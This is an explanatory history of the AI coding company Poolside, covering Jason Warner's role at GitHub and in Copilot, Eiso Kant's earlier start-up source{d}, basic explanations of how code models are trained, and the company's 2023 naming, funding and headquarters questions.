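# The founding of Poolside: Jason Warner, Eiso Kant and the 2023 launch

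## What Poolside is, and Jason Warner's part in GitHub and Copilot

Poolside is an American artificial intelligence company that trains its own models for writing software. Jason Warner and Eiso Kant founded it in 2023. Warner had been chief technology officer of GitHub, the website where programmers store and collaborate on code, and Kant had run source{d}, a start-up that applied machine learning to source code. The company is headquartered in San Francisco. Its mission, according to Poolside's *Company Overview and Main Products*, is to harness artificial general intelligence, "starting with software development".

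In August 2026 Poolside changed course sharply. Nvidia agreed to pay $6bn for a non-exclusive licence to the Model Factory, the software Poolside uses to build its models, and to offer jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff. Nvidia is also investing $1bn, at a valuation of $12bn before the new money. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* that the founders are staying. The 109 make up most of the technical staff, since Kant had said a few weeks earlier that Poolside had fewer than 115 engineers and researchers, in an interview that the AI newsletter Latent Space quoted alongside the news. The founders told investors that they had had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2bn for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia processors to train models, and had not secured the money in time. They now expect AI's lasting value to come from scientific discovery, but in August they were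 "not ready to share the updated vision".

### How a model writes code

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the right answer slightly more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can generate text by repeatedly choosing a next piece and adding it to the passage. Source code is text, so the same procedure produces a model that writes programs.

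A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Their count is a rough measure of the model's size but a poor measure of its ability. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Poolside's Laguna S 2.1, from July 2026, is much better at programming with only 118 billion.

A foundation model is a large model that a company trains from scratch on broad data so that many products can be built on it. Training one is expensive. It is cheaper to fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on narrower material, such as code. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, began with a fine-tuned version of another company's model, while Poolside chose to train its own foundation model.

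The simplest use of such a model is code completion, in which software suggests the next words or lines while a programmer types. At the other extreme is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Warner and Kant see programming as a way to get from code completion to AGI, partly because of a second kind of training called reinforcement learning. The model learns by trial and error, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

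Code suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the result. A model that only predicts text learns to write code that resembles existing code, but resemblance is a poor guide to whether a program works. In Tessl's *GitHub CoPilot to Poolside* (2024), Warner gives the example of a misplaced comma, which a person reading an essay can overlook but a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, cannot. With reinforcement learning, a developer can have a model write a program, then run the program and base the reward on what happens. Poolside calls its version reinforcement learning from code execution feedback, or RLCEF.

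### From Canonical to GitHub

Warner started programming at about 17, on a school placement at an IBM office in Connecticut. In 2024 he told Dare to Disrupt, a podcast about Penn State graduates, that he started using the free operating system Linux as a student because he could not afford software. He then held several jobs early in his career, including a year at Enron and a period running engineering at an anti-fraud start-up.

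Warner oversaw product engineering at Canonical for the desktop and phone editions of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. He then became vice president of engineering at Heroku, a service that runs applications for programmers so that they don't have to manage servers. Both companies made products for software developers, and Warner says that by the time he joined GitHub in 2017 he had become "very deeply steeped in all things developers".

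Sources disagree about Warner's title when he joined GitHub. On Dare to Disrupt, he recalls joining as chief technology officer. ELC's *Keynote by Jason Warner*, a speaker's biography from a network for engineering leaders, lists him as senior vice president of technology first and chief technology officer later. The biography describes the second job in the present tense, so it was presumably written while he held that job. That makes it more trustworthy on the order of the titles than a passing remark he made three years after leaving. The biography doesn't give a date for the change.

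As senior vice president, Warner helped to expand the engineering, product and security teams and set the product plan. As chief technology officer, the job relevant to Copilot, he headed an Office of the CTO, whose mission was "to explore the unknown and non-existent aspects of technology and software".

Warner describes a much wider role than either title suggests. He told Dare to Disrupt that at one time or another he ran product, engineering, design, security, data, infrastructure, marketing, human resources, and corporate and business development, which was everything except finance and sales. He says he took on so much because GitHub had little active leadership. Three of its four co-founders no longer took part in the business when he arrived, and the fourth had stopped coming to work and eventually decided to hire a new chief executive to replace himself. Warner calls himself "the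 proxy head of everything" in that period. This is his recollection alone, though the biography supports the part about the engineering, product and security teams.

He says that when he joined GitHub, it was about ten years old, had become stagnant, and had not released much for some time. Programmers used it to store repositories, which hold a project's files and the history of every change, and to propose changes to one another's work. They mostly used other companies' tools to build their programs, test them, check them for security holes, and put them on servers.

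Warner wanted GitHub to cover that whole path. He described the goal as an end-to-end software development platform "infused by intelligence". To build the platform, GitHub added Actions, which automates testing and deployment, Codespaces, which lets a programmer work on a machine in the cloud, and other products for software packages and security. Adding the intelligence was harder in 2017. Warner tried to buy Kant's company, which he wanted "to become the AI inside of GitHub", but the bid failed.

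Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it was buying GitHub, and completed the deal that October. Warner says he was one of the two executives the deal required to stay.

### How Copilot came about

In 2024, Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, described Copilot's origin in detail in *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*, an episode of the investment firm Sequoia Capital's podcast. Dohmke came to GitHub from Microsoft, where he had worked for Nat Friedman, whose idea it was to buy GitHub. Dohmke managed the integration of the two companies.

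His story starts on a video call in June 2020, during lockdown. OpenAI was about to launch GPT-3 and had given GitHub early access. Oege de Moor, a member of the team, typed prompts into the model while the others watched, and the group soon wondered whether it could write code. It could at least produce real syntax. They tried several programming languages and also found flaws.

GitHub then tested what the model could do. It asked some of its senior engineers to submit coding exercises like those used in job interviews, and it collected Python functions from open source projects. Meanwhile, it worked with OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-3 for these tasks on publicly available source code from GitHub. By August 2020 the resulting model solved 92 per cent of the exercises and about 52 per cent of the functions from real projects. Dohmke attributes the gap to interview exercises stating what the code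 should do far more fully than real projects do. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how the model would have performed in daily work, and even that was enough to convince the team that it could build a product.

GitHub's own engineers got Copilot in early 2021. They gave it a net promoter score (the percentage of users who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who are unhappy with it) in the 70s out of a possible 100, which is high for a tool aimed at people who dislike changes to their working setup. GitHub opened a preview to outside programmers in June 2021. When the team reported that Copilot was writing 25 per cent of the Python code in files where it was switched on, Dohmke and colleagues sent them back to check the data. GitHub released Copilot to the general public in June 2022, by which time Dohmke was quoting 40 per cent. Both percentages come from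 GitHub and measure use, so they may include accepted suggestions that later turned out to contain bugs.

Dohmke remembers the GitHub team starting with about three researchers and then growing to a staff of five. He adds that this count is "cheating a little bit", because OpenAI and Microsoft had their own teams working on the model and the computing behind it.

The first Copilot only completed code. A programmer wrote a comment describing the code they wanted, or the first line of a function, and Copilot suggested the next line or the next ten. It did well on textbook problems such as sorting or testing for prime numbers, which GitHub often used in demonstrations. It had no chat window, and it could not take on a task, run its own code, detect an error and try again, so the programmer did that work. In August 2024, more than two years after Copilot's general release, Warner told Tessl that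 with code assistants "the developer is still front and center, hands on keyboard", and that answers got worse as a conversation grew longer.

GitHub also did not own the model behind Copilot. Dohmke told Sequoia Capital that this never worried him, because GitHub had always built on other people's data centres, chips and open source software, and a model was one more layer. He was sure some colleagues had wanted GitHub to have its own models.

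### How much of Copilot was Warner's

People who introduce Warner tend to mention Copilot, but they vary widely in how much credit they give him. The host of Dare to Disrupt credits him with "incubating" it as an experimental project. According to Tessl's page, he "led the development" of it, and the interviewer there, Guy Podjarny, goes further and says he "built up" Copilot. *Jason Warner*, AI Engineer's conference biography, makes the mildest claim, that he "helped bring" it to market.

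Warner told Dare to Disrupt that the products GitHub was developing when Microsoft bought it included the "very first version" of Copilot. He added that this work, together with a view of how AI would fit into the platform, was "ultimately how we got acquired". That would mean work on Copilot began by 2018, two years before the call that Dohmke describes. But a few minutes earlier in the same interview, Warner lists the products he went on to build, ending "eventually even" with Copilot, which appears to place it after the purchase. The transcript is too poorly punctuated to show what he meant.

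The Copilot that GitHub released cannot have existed in 2018, even in rough form, because it ran on a descendant of GPT-3, which had not yet been built. An earlier experiment in suggesting code with weaker models, or a plan for one, could quite plausibly have existed. Warner had tried to buy a company working on AI for code, so his interest in the field clearly came before the sale to Microsoft. He gives no details linking such an experiment to the work of 2020, so it is unclear whether any code, people or even the design carried over.

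Dohmke's account is hard to reconcile with Warner's suggestion that AI was a large part of why Microsoft wanted GitHub. He told Sequoia Capital that the case for buying the company had only "a little paragraph" about AI, which he describes as more of a moonshot than a proper idea. Every's *GitHub’s CEO on Getting 15 Million Developers to Trust AI* (2025), which draws on a later interview with Dohmke, also starts Copilot's story with GPT-3 in June 2020. When Dohmke told Sequoia how Copilot began, he credited de Moor with the first prompts and a developer called Alex with the name, and he did not mention Warner.

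Dohmke's account also calls for some caution. He was at Microsoft in 2018 and may not have known what GitHub's engineers were trying out before the deal. By 2024 he was running the company that sold Copilot while Warner was running a competitor, so he had little reason to credit Warner. He was also telling the story of a discovery, and such stories rarely include the executive who approved the budget and protected a few researchers from other demands, even when the work depended on that support.

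Warner has a fair claim to that second role, based on the dates. He was at GitHub through the experiments of 2020 and the internal release of early 2021, and left around the middle of 2021, close to the preview. His office existed to explore technology that GitHub did not yet have, and de Moor's group was doing that kind of work. So "incubated" is believable if it means that the work developed under his technical leadership. "Helped bring to market" is also fair for the preview, but the general release came about a year after he left. "Led the development" and "built" need evidence that he directed the work himself, and neither his own account nor Dohmke's contains any.

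Warner came to Poolside having seen, from a senior position, how quickly programmers took to a model that wrote code, and he knew the product and its customers. Copilot had not given him experience of training a foundation model, because OpenAI trained the model.

### "A job not done"

After leaving GitHub, Warner became a managing director at the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures, where he and Kant developed the idea for Poolside before founding it. He presents the company as continuing what he started at GitHub, which he calls "a job not done".

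Warner's criticism of Microsoft is restrained. He told Dare to Disrupt that people who sell a company have no right to be angry when the buyer sees it differently, and that he had even less right because he was never a founder. He granted that GitHub was having "amazing success from a monetary perspective". But he said the product "is starting to get stagnant again", as it had been when he arrived in 2017, and that GitHub no longer had the same vision of where software was going.

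The remark is hard to defend as a judgement on GitHub's output. In the same year, Dohmke was describing Copilot Workspace, a project of GitHub's incubation team, and predicting that AI agents would soon do much of the work of software engineering. According to Every, by May 2025 Copilot had 15 million users, had an agent that could take on whole tasks, and had received more than 100 updates since January. Warner was also running a competitor when he made the remark.

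Warner's vision went beyond a better assistant. He expected autonomous software within a couple of years, followed by what he calls ephemeral software, which an AI writes on the spot for a single purpose and which then disappears. He saw correctness as the obstacle. He estimated that AI-written code in 2024 was perhaps 80 per cent right, and a program that nobody reads before it runs has to be much more accurate. Part of his answer was that the checks developers apply between writing code and releasing it would "have to get moved into the models at some point". GitHub got its models from OpenAI and could ask it to make that change, but a company that wanted to do so itself would have to train its own model.

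## Eiso Kant and source{d}: machine learning on code before ChatGPT

Kant was chief executive and co-founder of source{d}, a company based in Madrid. The company called its field machine learning on code, or MLonCode, which means training models on source code so that they can predict, search, check or write it. The work ended in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. In *Inside the Model Factory*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, Kant calls it the biggest failure of his career.

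### The article that changed Kant's plans

In May 2015 Andrej Karpathy, then at Stanford, published *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, an article about a kind of neural network that can generate text. Kant told Latent Space that after reading it he pivoted his start-up at the time "overnight" to building networks that could write code.

Karpathy's networks worked on single characters. He explains the training with the word "hello", which gives four examples: "e" should follow "h", "l" should follow "he", "l" should follow "hel", and "o" should follow "hell". The network's internal numbers start out random, so its first predictions are poor. In his example, the network scores "o" at 4.1 after "h" and the correct "e" at only 2.2. Training adjusts each of these internal numbers slightly to raise the score for "e" and lower the others, so next time "e" might get 2.3.

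The two "l"s in "hello" show why the network needs a memory, since the same input should lead to "l" the first time and "o" the second. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state and updates it at every character:

`new state = tanh(A × old state + B × current character)`

A and B are tables of numbers that training adjusts, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. The same calculation works on tokens, which are larger chunks of text such as words or parts of words. Most later language models predict tokens instead of characters.

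The hidden state also limits the network. It has a fixed size, so any information the network uses from earlier in the text has to fit into it and survive an update at every character. Training the network to keep the right information is hard because the correction for a mistake passes back through every step in between, and tends to shrink until almost nothing reaches the character that mattered. Karpathy used an improved version called a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which has a separate memory and gates that control when to write to it, clear it or use it. Even so, he passed corrections back through at most 100 characters.

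Karpathy trained some of these LSTMs, with about 10 million parameters each, on 474MB of code from Linux. The output looked like real code, with matching brackets and tidy indentation, but he doubted that it would compile. It used undefined variables. One function compared a variable with itself, and others returned a value despite being declared to return nothing. The definition of a variable may come hundreds of characters before its use, so a network with a short memory tends to make these mistakes.

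In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Li measured how much the memory helped prediction. They found a cell in one network that tracked an open quotation for about 230 characters, more than twice the distance that corrections could travel. But on Linux code their best network had a prediction error of 0.84, compared with 0.889 for a simple statistical model that used only the previous 20 characters. Most of what anyone could predict about code in 2015 depended on nearby text. Kant's belief that neural networks should generalise to almost anything, including programming, went far beyond this evidence, and he now describes it as "completely unreasonable".

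### Collecting the world's code

source{d} began with data. By February 2017 it had 100TB of GitHub repositories in storage, according to Markovtsev and Kant (2017), in *Topic modeling of public repositories at scale using names in source code*. Their study drew on about 18 million repositories that they had retrieved in October 2016.

A year later the company released a smaller, public collection, described in *Public Git Archive* (Markovtsev and Long, 2018). It started with every GitHub repository that had at least 50 stars, the bookmarks that users give to projects they like. That produced 187,352 addresses. More than 3,000 of the repositories had become inaccessible by the time source{d} tried to copy them, 82 for legal reasons, and its software could not process some others. The remaining 182,014 took up 3.0TB. Their current versions held 15.9 billion lines of code in 455 languages,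 and the archive also included the history of changes. The largest earlier dataset in the paper's comparison had 352 million lines, all in Java.

GitHub has many forks, which are users' own copies of a project. source{d} grouped repositories that shared the same first commit and stored their common history only once. It chose repositories by their stars, and Markovtsev and Long acknowledge that popular projects may not represent code in general.

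Another source{d} tool, Babelfish, turned a program's text into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure. A conditional statement, for instance, becomes a node with one branch for the condition and another for the instructions to run if it is true. Syntax trees normally differ between programming languages, so Babelfish labelled the parts of every tree from a shared list of about 200 roles, such as "identifier" for a name. An analysis designed for one language could then work on others.

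Babelfish did not support every language, so when source{d} extracted names from the Public Git Archive, it had to use a cruder tool for the rest. It then threw out about a fifth of the 62 million names to remove that tool's mistakes.

### Learning from names

Programmers use ordinary words when they name things in their code, so the names are a good clue to what a program is about. Markovtsev and Kant treated each of 13.6 million repositories as a "bag of words", a list of the names in it and how often each occurred. An algorithm found names that tended to occur together, and the researchers labelled the resulting 256 topics by hand, spending up to half an hour on each. A topic with words such as "plot", "numpy" and "matplotlib" became "Machine Learning, Data Science". Ten topics were human languages, because programmers often name things in their own language.

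This can sort projects by subject, but a bag of words doesn't record word order, so the model could not have written code.

Programmers also run words together, since most languages forbid spaces in names. Simple rules can split `simpleBlogSearch` at its capitals and `simple_blog_search` at its underscores, but not `simpleblogsearch`. Markovtsev, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Splitting source code identifiers using Bidirectional LSTM Recurrent Neural Network*, estimated that such rules fail completely on up to 7.5 per cent of names and leave pieces that need further splitting in 15 per cent of the rest.

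They trained an LSTM to do it. The network processes the 16 letters of `simpleblogsearch` from left to right and from right to left, then gives each letter a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to mark a split. Using both directions helps because, going forwards, the letters "simple" could still turn out to be the start of "simplest", and only the letters after them rule that out. The correct answer splits the name after the sixth and tenth letters, which gives "simple blog search".

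| Name in the code | Split by rules alone | Split by the network |
|---|---|---|
| `simpleblogsearch` | simpleblogsearch | simple blog search |
| `rESETTOUCHCONTROLS` | r esettouchcontrols | reset touch controls |
| `GPUSHADERDESC_GETCACHEID` | gpushaderdesc getcacheid | gpu shader desc get cache id |

The training data needed no human labels because it came from names in which programmers had already marked the joins with capitals or underscores. The researchers removed these marks and trained the network to put the splits back. After filtering, they had 34.9 million examples, and training took about 14 hours on two gaming graphics cards. On names held back for testing, 95 per cent of the splits the network made were correct, and it found 96 per cent of the true ones. A simpler method based on word frequencies got 93 and 89 per cent, so the neural network's advantage was modest. The test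 names had also originally contained marked joins, and the network may do worse on names that never had them.

### Reviewing code with Lookout

With Lookout, source{d} tried to bring its models to working programmers. When someone proposed a change to a project on GitHub, Lookout sent the change to a set of analysis programs and posted their suggestions as comments, which the programmer could accept with a click. *STYLE-ANALYZER* (Markovtsev, Long and colleagues, 2019) describes one of these programs, which corrected code formatting.

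Their tool learned each project's formatting style from its existing files. It predicted whether to put a space, a new line, an indent or nothing at every gap between two pieces of code, and whether to use single or double quotation marks. Each prediction was based on the five pieces of code on either side and the nearest two levels of the syntax tree. The model was a set of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests. The researchers chose decision trees because they could convert the tests into rules that people can read. One rule, which put a new line and an indent after the opening brace of an "if" statement, had applied 3,230 times in training, with 97.5 per cent accuracy.

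Across 19 popular JavaScript projects, the tool made a prediction in 95 per cent of places and reproduced the original formatting in 94 per cent of those. It did badly on the smallest project, which had only 467 lines to learn from. As a better test of its usefulness, the researchers then planted 170 formatting mistakes. With the rules set strictly enough for 95 per cent of its suggestions to be right, the tool made suggestions for only about 60 per cent of the mistakes, so it correctly fixed a little over half of them.

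Markovtsev and colleagues ended the paper by proposing a different design. A much larger model would first learn formatting from millions of repositories, which would take most of the computing, and source{d} would then adapt it to a single project. Companies now use foundation models in the same way, but for much more than formatting. The paper came out in April 2019, only months before source{d} closed.

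None of these three models wrote programs. Kant told Latent Space that the company also tried other neural networks on the structure of code, added attention to LSTMs, and moved on to the Transformer after Google researchers introduced it in 2017. Attention, which the Transformer is built around, lets a model draw directly on earlier parts of a text instead of relying on one running summary. These experiments may well have come closer to a model that writes code, but most of source{d}'s published work was about understanding and tidying code that people had written.

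### Was it the first?

Codota and Kite were applying AI to code before source{d}, though some descriptions call source{d} the first company to do so. Codota began in Israel in 2013 and Kite in San Francisco in 2014, both to suggest code to programmers as they worked. Kant changed direction only after Karpathy's article in May 2015. Martin Monperrus, a researcher in the field who keeps a list of such companies, also puts Codota, Tabnine and DeepCode in the period before large language models.

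Academics were working on this even earlier, and Markovtsev and Long cite statistical language models of code from 2012 and 2013. source{d} can claim scale and openness. Markovtsev and Long describe their archive as the largest collection of Git repositories available for download at the time, and the company gave it away along with much of its software.

### GitHub's bid

Warner and Kant met when GitHub tried and failed to buy source{d}. Warner told Dare to Disrupt that they still became great friends, and he starts the story of Poolside with that failed bid.

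GitHub already had the code that source{d} had worked so hard to copy, so it was presumably interested in the people and their tools. The failed sale probably cost source{d}'s owners a lot. In June 2018 Microsoft agreed to buy GitHub for $7.5bn in Microsoft stock, so any GitHub shares the owners had received for their company would have become Microsoft shares. Instead they kept a start-up that lasted only about another year and a half.

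### Why source{d} failed

Sources date the company to either 2015 or 2016. Kant says an existing start-up changed direction in 2015, and the GitHub data shows the new work was well under way by October 2016. He says it lasted "four or five years", until the end of 2019, with a group of 40 people and $12m of investors' money.

That was not much money for such an ambitious project. Over four years it comes to $3m a year, or $75,000 per person if the team was at full size throughout. Salaries must have taken most of it, leaving little for computing.

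Kant's explanation is partly that the market was not ready. "No one cared," he told Latent Space. That is an overstatement, since GitHub tried to buy the company. Some of its contemporaries also found buyers. Codota bought Tabnine and later took its name, and the security company Snyk bought DeepCode.

Source{d}'s products may have been part of the problem. *SOURCE{D}*, a profile of the company by the Spanish university IE, describes "open-source components" for large-scale code analysis that would become the building blocks of future developer tools. In *Source{d} Applies Machine Learning to Help Companies Manage Their Code Bases*, Kant made a good case for such tools, comparing searching for code on GitHub to searching the web in 1996 and complaining that no developer tool learned from the code people had already written. But customers who bought the components still had to build the tools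 themselves. The finished product was also hard to sell, because a team that wanted tidy formatting could install a free tool such as Prettier if it accepted that tool's style.

The weakness of the models seems to me the wrong thing to leave out of any explanation, and it probably mattered most.

A network that cannot keep track of its own variables cannot write useful programs, and nobody had a much better one while source{d} was in business. Programmers adopted Copilot quickly once a stronger model existed, which suggests that they had wanted such a tool before it was available.

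Kant also blames the company's own choices. He says that it was on the right track but "should have just kept scaling up", by training ever larger models on more data. He admits that this was not obvious then. In January 2020, just after source{d}'s work ended, OpenAI published its scaling laws, which showed that a language model's prediction error falls predictably as its size, training data and computing power grow. Kant's company had an unusually large store of code to train on, but with $12m to cover everything, it could not have scaled up very far.

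### Athenian

Kant's next company, Athenian, analysed how engineering teams work rather than building models that write code. He says his family became a focus in this period. He also says he hardly looked at language models for two years, which he calls a "big mistake". When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people texted him about his old work, and he went back to the presentations he had given at source{d}. He told Latent Space it felt like a vindication.

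## Setting up the company in 2023: name, money, location and first staff

Within six months of ChatGPT's release, Kant and Warner had founded and named their company and raised $26m. They came up with the idea while recording their podcast, Developing Leadership, according to Newcomer's *Former GitHub CTO Jason Warner Raises $26 Million for Foundation Model Code* (2023). Warner had taken the news to Newcomer himself, and the article appeared on 24 May 2023.

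A year later, Warner told Dare to Disrupt that the story "starts at GitHub", where he arrived in 2017 already expecting AI to transform software development, and where he met Kant. The two accounts are compatible, since the later one covers how the founders knew each other and why Warner cared about the subject, and the earlier one covers when they thought of starting Poolside.

Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, says Warner and Kant planned a set of AI tools for developers over the six years after they met. That is hard to believe, because for much of that time Kant was paying little attention to language models and Warner had a job at GitHub. The rest of Contrary's history follows Warner's interview closely, so Contrary probably combined a friendship and a long-held opinion into a joint plan.

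### When did Poolside start?

In *Poolside's journey to AGI*, the company's own account, Wang, Zinov, Warner and Kant date its founding to April 2023 in San Francisco. That is roughly consistent with the "early 2023" given in Berthelot and Ghosh's (2024) Bloomberg report, *AI startup Poolside nears $3 billion valuation before ever releasing product*.

Sifted's *US AI startup Poolside raises $126m seed round and relocates to France* (2023) gives May instead. The first announcement came that month, and The Org's *Eiso Kant*, an online career profile, also lists May as the month Kant left Athenian for Poolside. The founders could easily have set up the company in April and started working on it full-time in May.

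An older version of Wikipedia's *Poolside AI* gives the founding date as 10 July 2023. This can't be right, because Poolside had announced its first funding seven weeks earlier. It could be the date the French subsidiary was registered. The subsidiary existed by late August, and an editor who thought of Poolside as "a French startup", as the article called it, might well have looked in the French company register. But this is a guess, since the article cites no register entry and dates a move to Paris to August 2024, a year after Sifted reported one. April is the best available date for the founding of the company itself.

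### From Snowball to Poolside

The founders first called the company Snowball. In 2024 Warner told Dare to Disrupt that his credit card still had that name on it. Trademark lawyers ruled out the name because a large cloud provider already had a data product called Snowball. Contrary Research identifies the product as AWS Snowball, which Amazon's cloud business offered for moving large amounts of data.

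The new name came out of a negotiation over computing. According to Warner, he and Kant were trying to raise money but had not yet taken any. They were considering a deal with one of the smaller hyperscalers, which Warner doesn't name but says was not Microsoft. The deal was modelled on OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. The two sides would split the company 49/51, and the hyperscaler would pay for the company's computing from then on. Warner doesn't specify which side would have had the 51 per cent.

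The founders had travelled to the hyperscaler's conference for the talks. Its executives didn't want their own team to overhear, because a deal would imply that the team no longer mattered, so they suggested talking by the pool, or "pool side".

Warner required a fun, short name with two syllables and no more than ten letters, preferably eight, and the matching .ai web address had to be available. "Poolside" has eight letters. Kant phoned him that night to say it would probably be the name, and a friend in product marketing told Warner that people would love it or hate it but would remember it.

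Warner is the only source for this story, and he told it as a funny one. The only independent detail in Contrary's shorter version is the name of Amazon's product. Warner's comments to Newcomer in May 2023 give some support for the talks themselves. He said that Poolside was discussing a partnership with a large technology company, and that its talks with "the hyperscaler" had moved quickly from cloud computing credits to conversations with top executives. This may have been the same company as in the pool story.

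No such deal appears in the reports of Poolside's 2023 funding. A deal like that would have solved the computing problem at once, but the founders would have given up about half the company before they had a product. They sold shares to a group of investors instead.

### The first $26m

Poolside raised its seed round, a start-up's first substantial sale of shares, in two parts. Newcomer reported the first, of $26m, on 24 May. Redpoint, Warner's firm, put in $20m of it. Erica Brescia and Jacob Effron led the investment for Redpoint, and Brescia joined Poolside's board. Warner stepped back from Redpoint to run Poolside.

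Most of the first money came from Warner's colleagues. Brescia had also worked with him at GitHub, where she was chief operating officer. Venture capital firms often back people they know, and Redpoint's partners had watched Warner judge other people's companies for two years, so they knew more about him than most investors know about a founder. But these ties make the $26m weak evidence of what anyone outside that circle thought of the plan.

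### The $100m extension

On 24 August Sifted, citing two people directly involved, reported that Poolside had extended the round by $100m, to $126m. Xavier Niel, a French telecoms billionaire, and Felicis, an American venture capital firm, led the extension. The other investors included Rodolphe Saadé, who runs the shipping group CMA CGM; the investment firms Motier Ventures, NewWave and Frst; and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank. Sifted did not say how much each investor put in, so it is unclear how much of the $100m was public money.

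The valuation is uncertain too. Contrary Research puts it at $526m, but its figure for the next round, in October 2024, is $2bn, whereas Poolside confirmed $3bn.

In August 2023 Poolside had fewer than ten people. Its funding came to more than $12.6m per person, while source{d} had raised $12m in total. The cost of training a foundation model can explain a sum that large, but salaries can't.

Warner had told Newcomer that he was aiming for a model with a trillion parameters. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text or code, and a common rule of thumb in 2023 was to use about 20 tokens per parameter. For a trillion parameters, that gives:

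`6 × 10^12 parameters × (2 × 10^13) tokens = 1.2 × 10^26 operations`

An H100, Nvidia's leading AI processor at the time, might perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. One H100 would need about 83 million hours, or 9,500 years, and 10,000 of them would need nearly a year. If each cost $2 an hour to rent, the total would be about $167m.

On these assumptions, the first $26m would have paid for less than a sixth of one training run, and even the full $126m would not have covered it. The cost of the run excludes staff, data, experiments and failed attempts. A company can start with smaller models and save money with designs that use only some of their parameters for each token, but $26m was clearly not enough for what Warner had in mind.

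The processors also have to work together. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2TB, and an H100 has 80GB of memory, so holding the model alone takes 25 H100s. Training needs several times more memory, because the computer also has to store the corrections to the parameters. AI companies therefore need GPU clusters, in which fast connections link many graphics processors, and can't simply rent separate machines wherever they are cheap.

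Warner told Dare to Disrupt that OpenAI had proved that scale matters, which he called a blessing and a curse: "We have to be on that treadmill." Investors had already accepted this argument when they backed Mistral, a French company that also trains its own models. Sifted noted that Mistral had raised a €105m seed round four weeks after its founding. Poolside's round was huge for a company of its size but fairly normal for a new AI lab in the summer of 2023.

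### Niel as investor and supplier

Sifted's sources said that Poolside was already working with Scaleway, a cloud provider in Paris, to build its GPU clusters. Scaleway is a subsidiary of iliad, the telecoms group that Niel founded and controls. Niel was therefore both a lead investor in Poolside and the owner of a company that expected to supply it.

Scaleway was about to have a lot of computing power to rent out. In September 2023 iliad announced that it was investing €200m in AI, and on 5 October Scaleway (2023) set out the terms for using Nabuchodonosor, a new supercomputer built from Nvidia's H100 systems. Niel stood to gain from both his shares in Poolside and the rent, and part of what he invested could come back to his group as revenue.

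This had advantages for Poolside, because companies were competing hard for processors in 2023 and an investor with a new supercomputer could offer something that Felicis or Redpoint couldn't. The risk for the other shareholders was that Poolside might spend their money on overpriced computing, or on Scaleway's machines when better ones were available elsewhere. There is no sign that this happened, but Sifted's report doesn't give Niel's stake or Scaleway's prices, so it is impossible to tell how good a deal Poolside got.

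The relationship was public but not exclusive. In November 2023 Kant spoke at Scaleway's ai-Pulse conference, held at Station F, a start-up campus that Niel had founded. By September 2024, according to Berthelot and Ghosh, Poolside had also signed several deals for Nvidia processors with Iris Energy, an Australian data centre company. Poolside had to wait for the $500m it raised that October to get the cluster of 10,000 processors it wanted.

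### Did the headquarters move to Paris?

Sifted's sources also said in August 2023 that Poolside had opened a French subsidiary and decided to move its headquarters to Paris.

Sifted attributed Paris's appeal to AI founders to plentiful, low-cost talent, and named Mistral, Nabla and Dust as companies already there. A few months earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had announced a €500m plan to encourage new AI companies. Poolside had just found a French computing supplier and French investors, including a state bank. Kant also had a connection to the city, since Sifted describes Athenian as based there.

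Margarida Garcia, Poolside's vice president of operations, later gave a slightly different reason. She said in Sifted's *'We have to build a very strong revenue engine'* (2024) that the company had found it could attract much more senior people in Europe. This makes sense for a small lab, because it had fewer rivals for experienced researchers there than in San Francisco, where it would have been bidding against OpenAI and other rich companies.

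Berthelot and Ghosh called Poolside "Paris-based" in September 2024, but they attributed its move there to "reports", and the company had not answered their request for comment. The investor Redpoint's web page *Poolside* also gives Paris as the company's location.

In October 2024, Poolside contradicted all this, telling Sifted that its headquarters was still in the United States and that it had built a team on both continents.

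Poolside is an American company today, according to its legal documents. Its terms of use (2026) identify it as Poolside, Inc., a Delaware corporation with offices on Market Street in San Francisco, which matches its company overview. There is no good evidence that the parent company ever left the United States, and opening a subsidiary abroad doesn't amount to moving. Poolside also has a subsidiary in Zurich, with both founders on its board, according to OnlineInfo.ch's *Poolside AI AG* (2026), but it is not generally described as a Swiss company.

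Sifted's sources may have been describing a plan that the founders later dropped, or using "headquarters" loosely to mean that most of the work would happen in France. People who had just put French money into the company had some reason to present it as French. By October 2024, Poolside was testing its product with large banks and the defence sector in North America as well as Europe, which gave it some reason to describe itself as American.

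Where Poolside was based matters less than it would for most companies, because its staff worked remotely. The San Francisco address includes a private mailbox number, so it is a poor guide to where anyone works. The Swiss company record from June 2026 lists Warner as living in Canada and Kant in Portugal. Garcia told Sifted that about 80 per cent of the team was in Europe in 2024 and that everyone met in Paris once a month. For staff, that meeting place was probably more important than the address on the company's contracts. Poolside still recruits across Europe, and its *Privacy Notice for EEA, Swiss, and UK Job Applicants* (2026) mentions that it may use employer-of-record firms, which formally employ people on another company's behalf.

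### The first staff

No full list of the first employees has come out, but three of them are known by name.

Of the first staff, Garcia has the clearest history. A speaker's biography from MIT Technology Review describes her as a founding team member. She had known Kant since the beginning of his first attempt at AI for code, source{d}, which she joined when it consisted only of its founders. She joined Lifebit, a genomics company, at the same early stage and stayed as chief operating officer until it had raised a $60m round. She then spent two years as an investor at Beacon Capital, where she helped raise the firm's first fund. Few companies of under ten people have someone with this much experience running operations. Poolside had to raise more money than either founder had attempted to raise for a start-up of his own, and Garcia had experience of fundraising as both a start-up executive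 and an investor.

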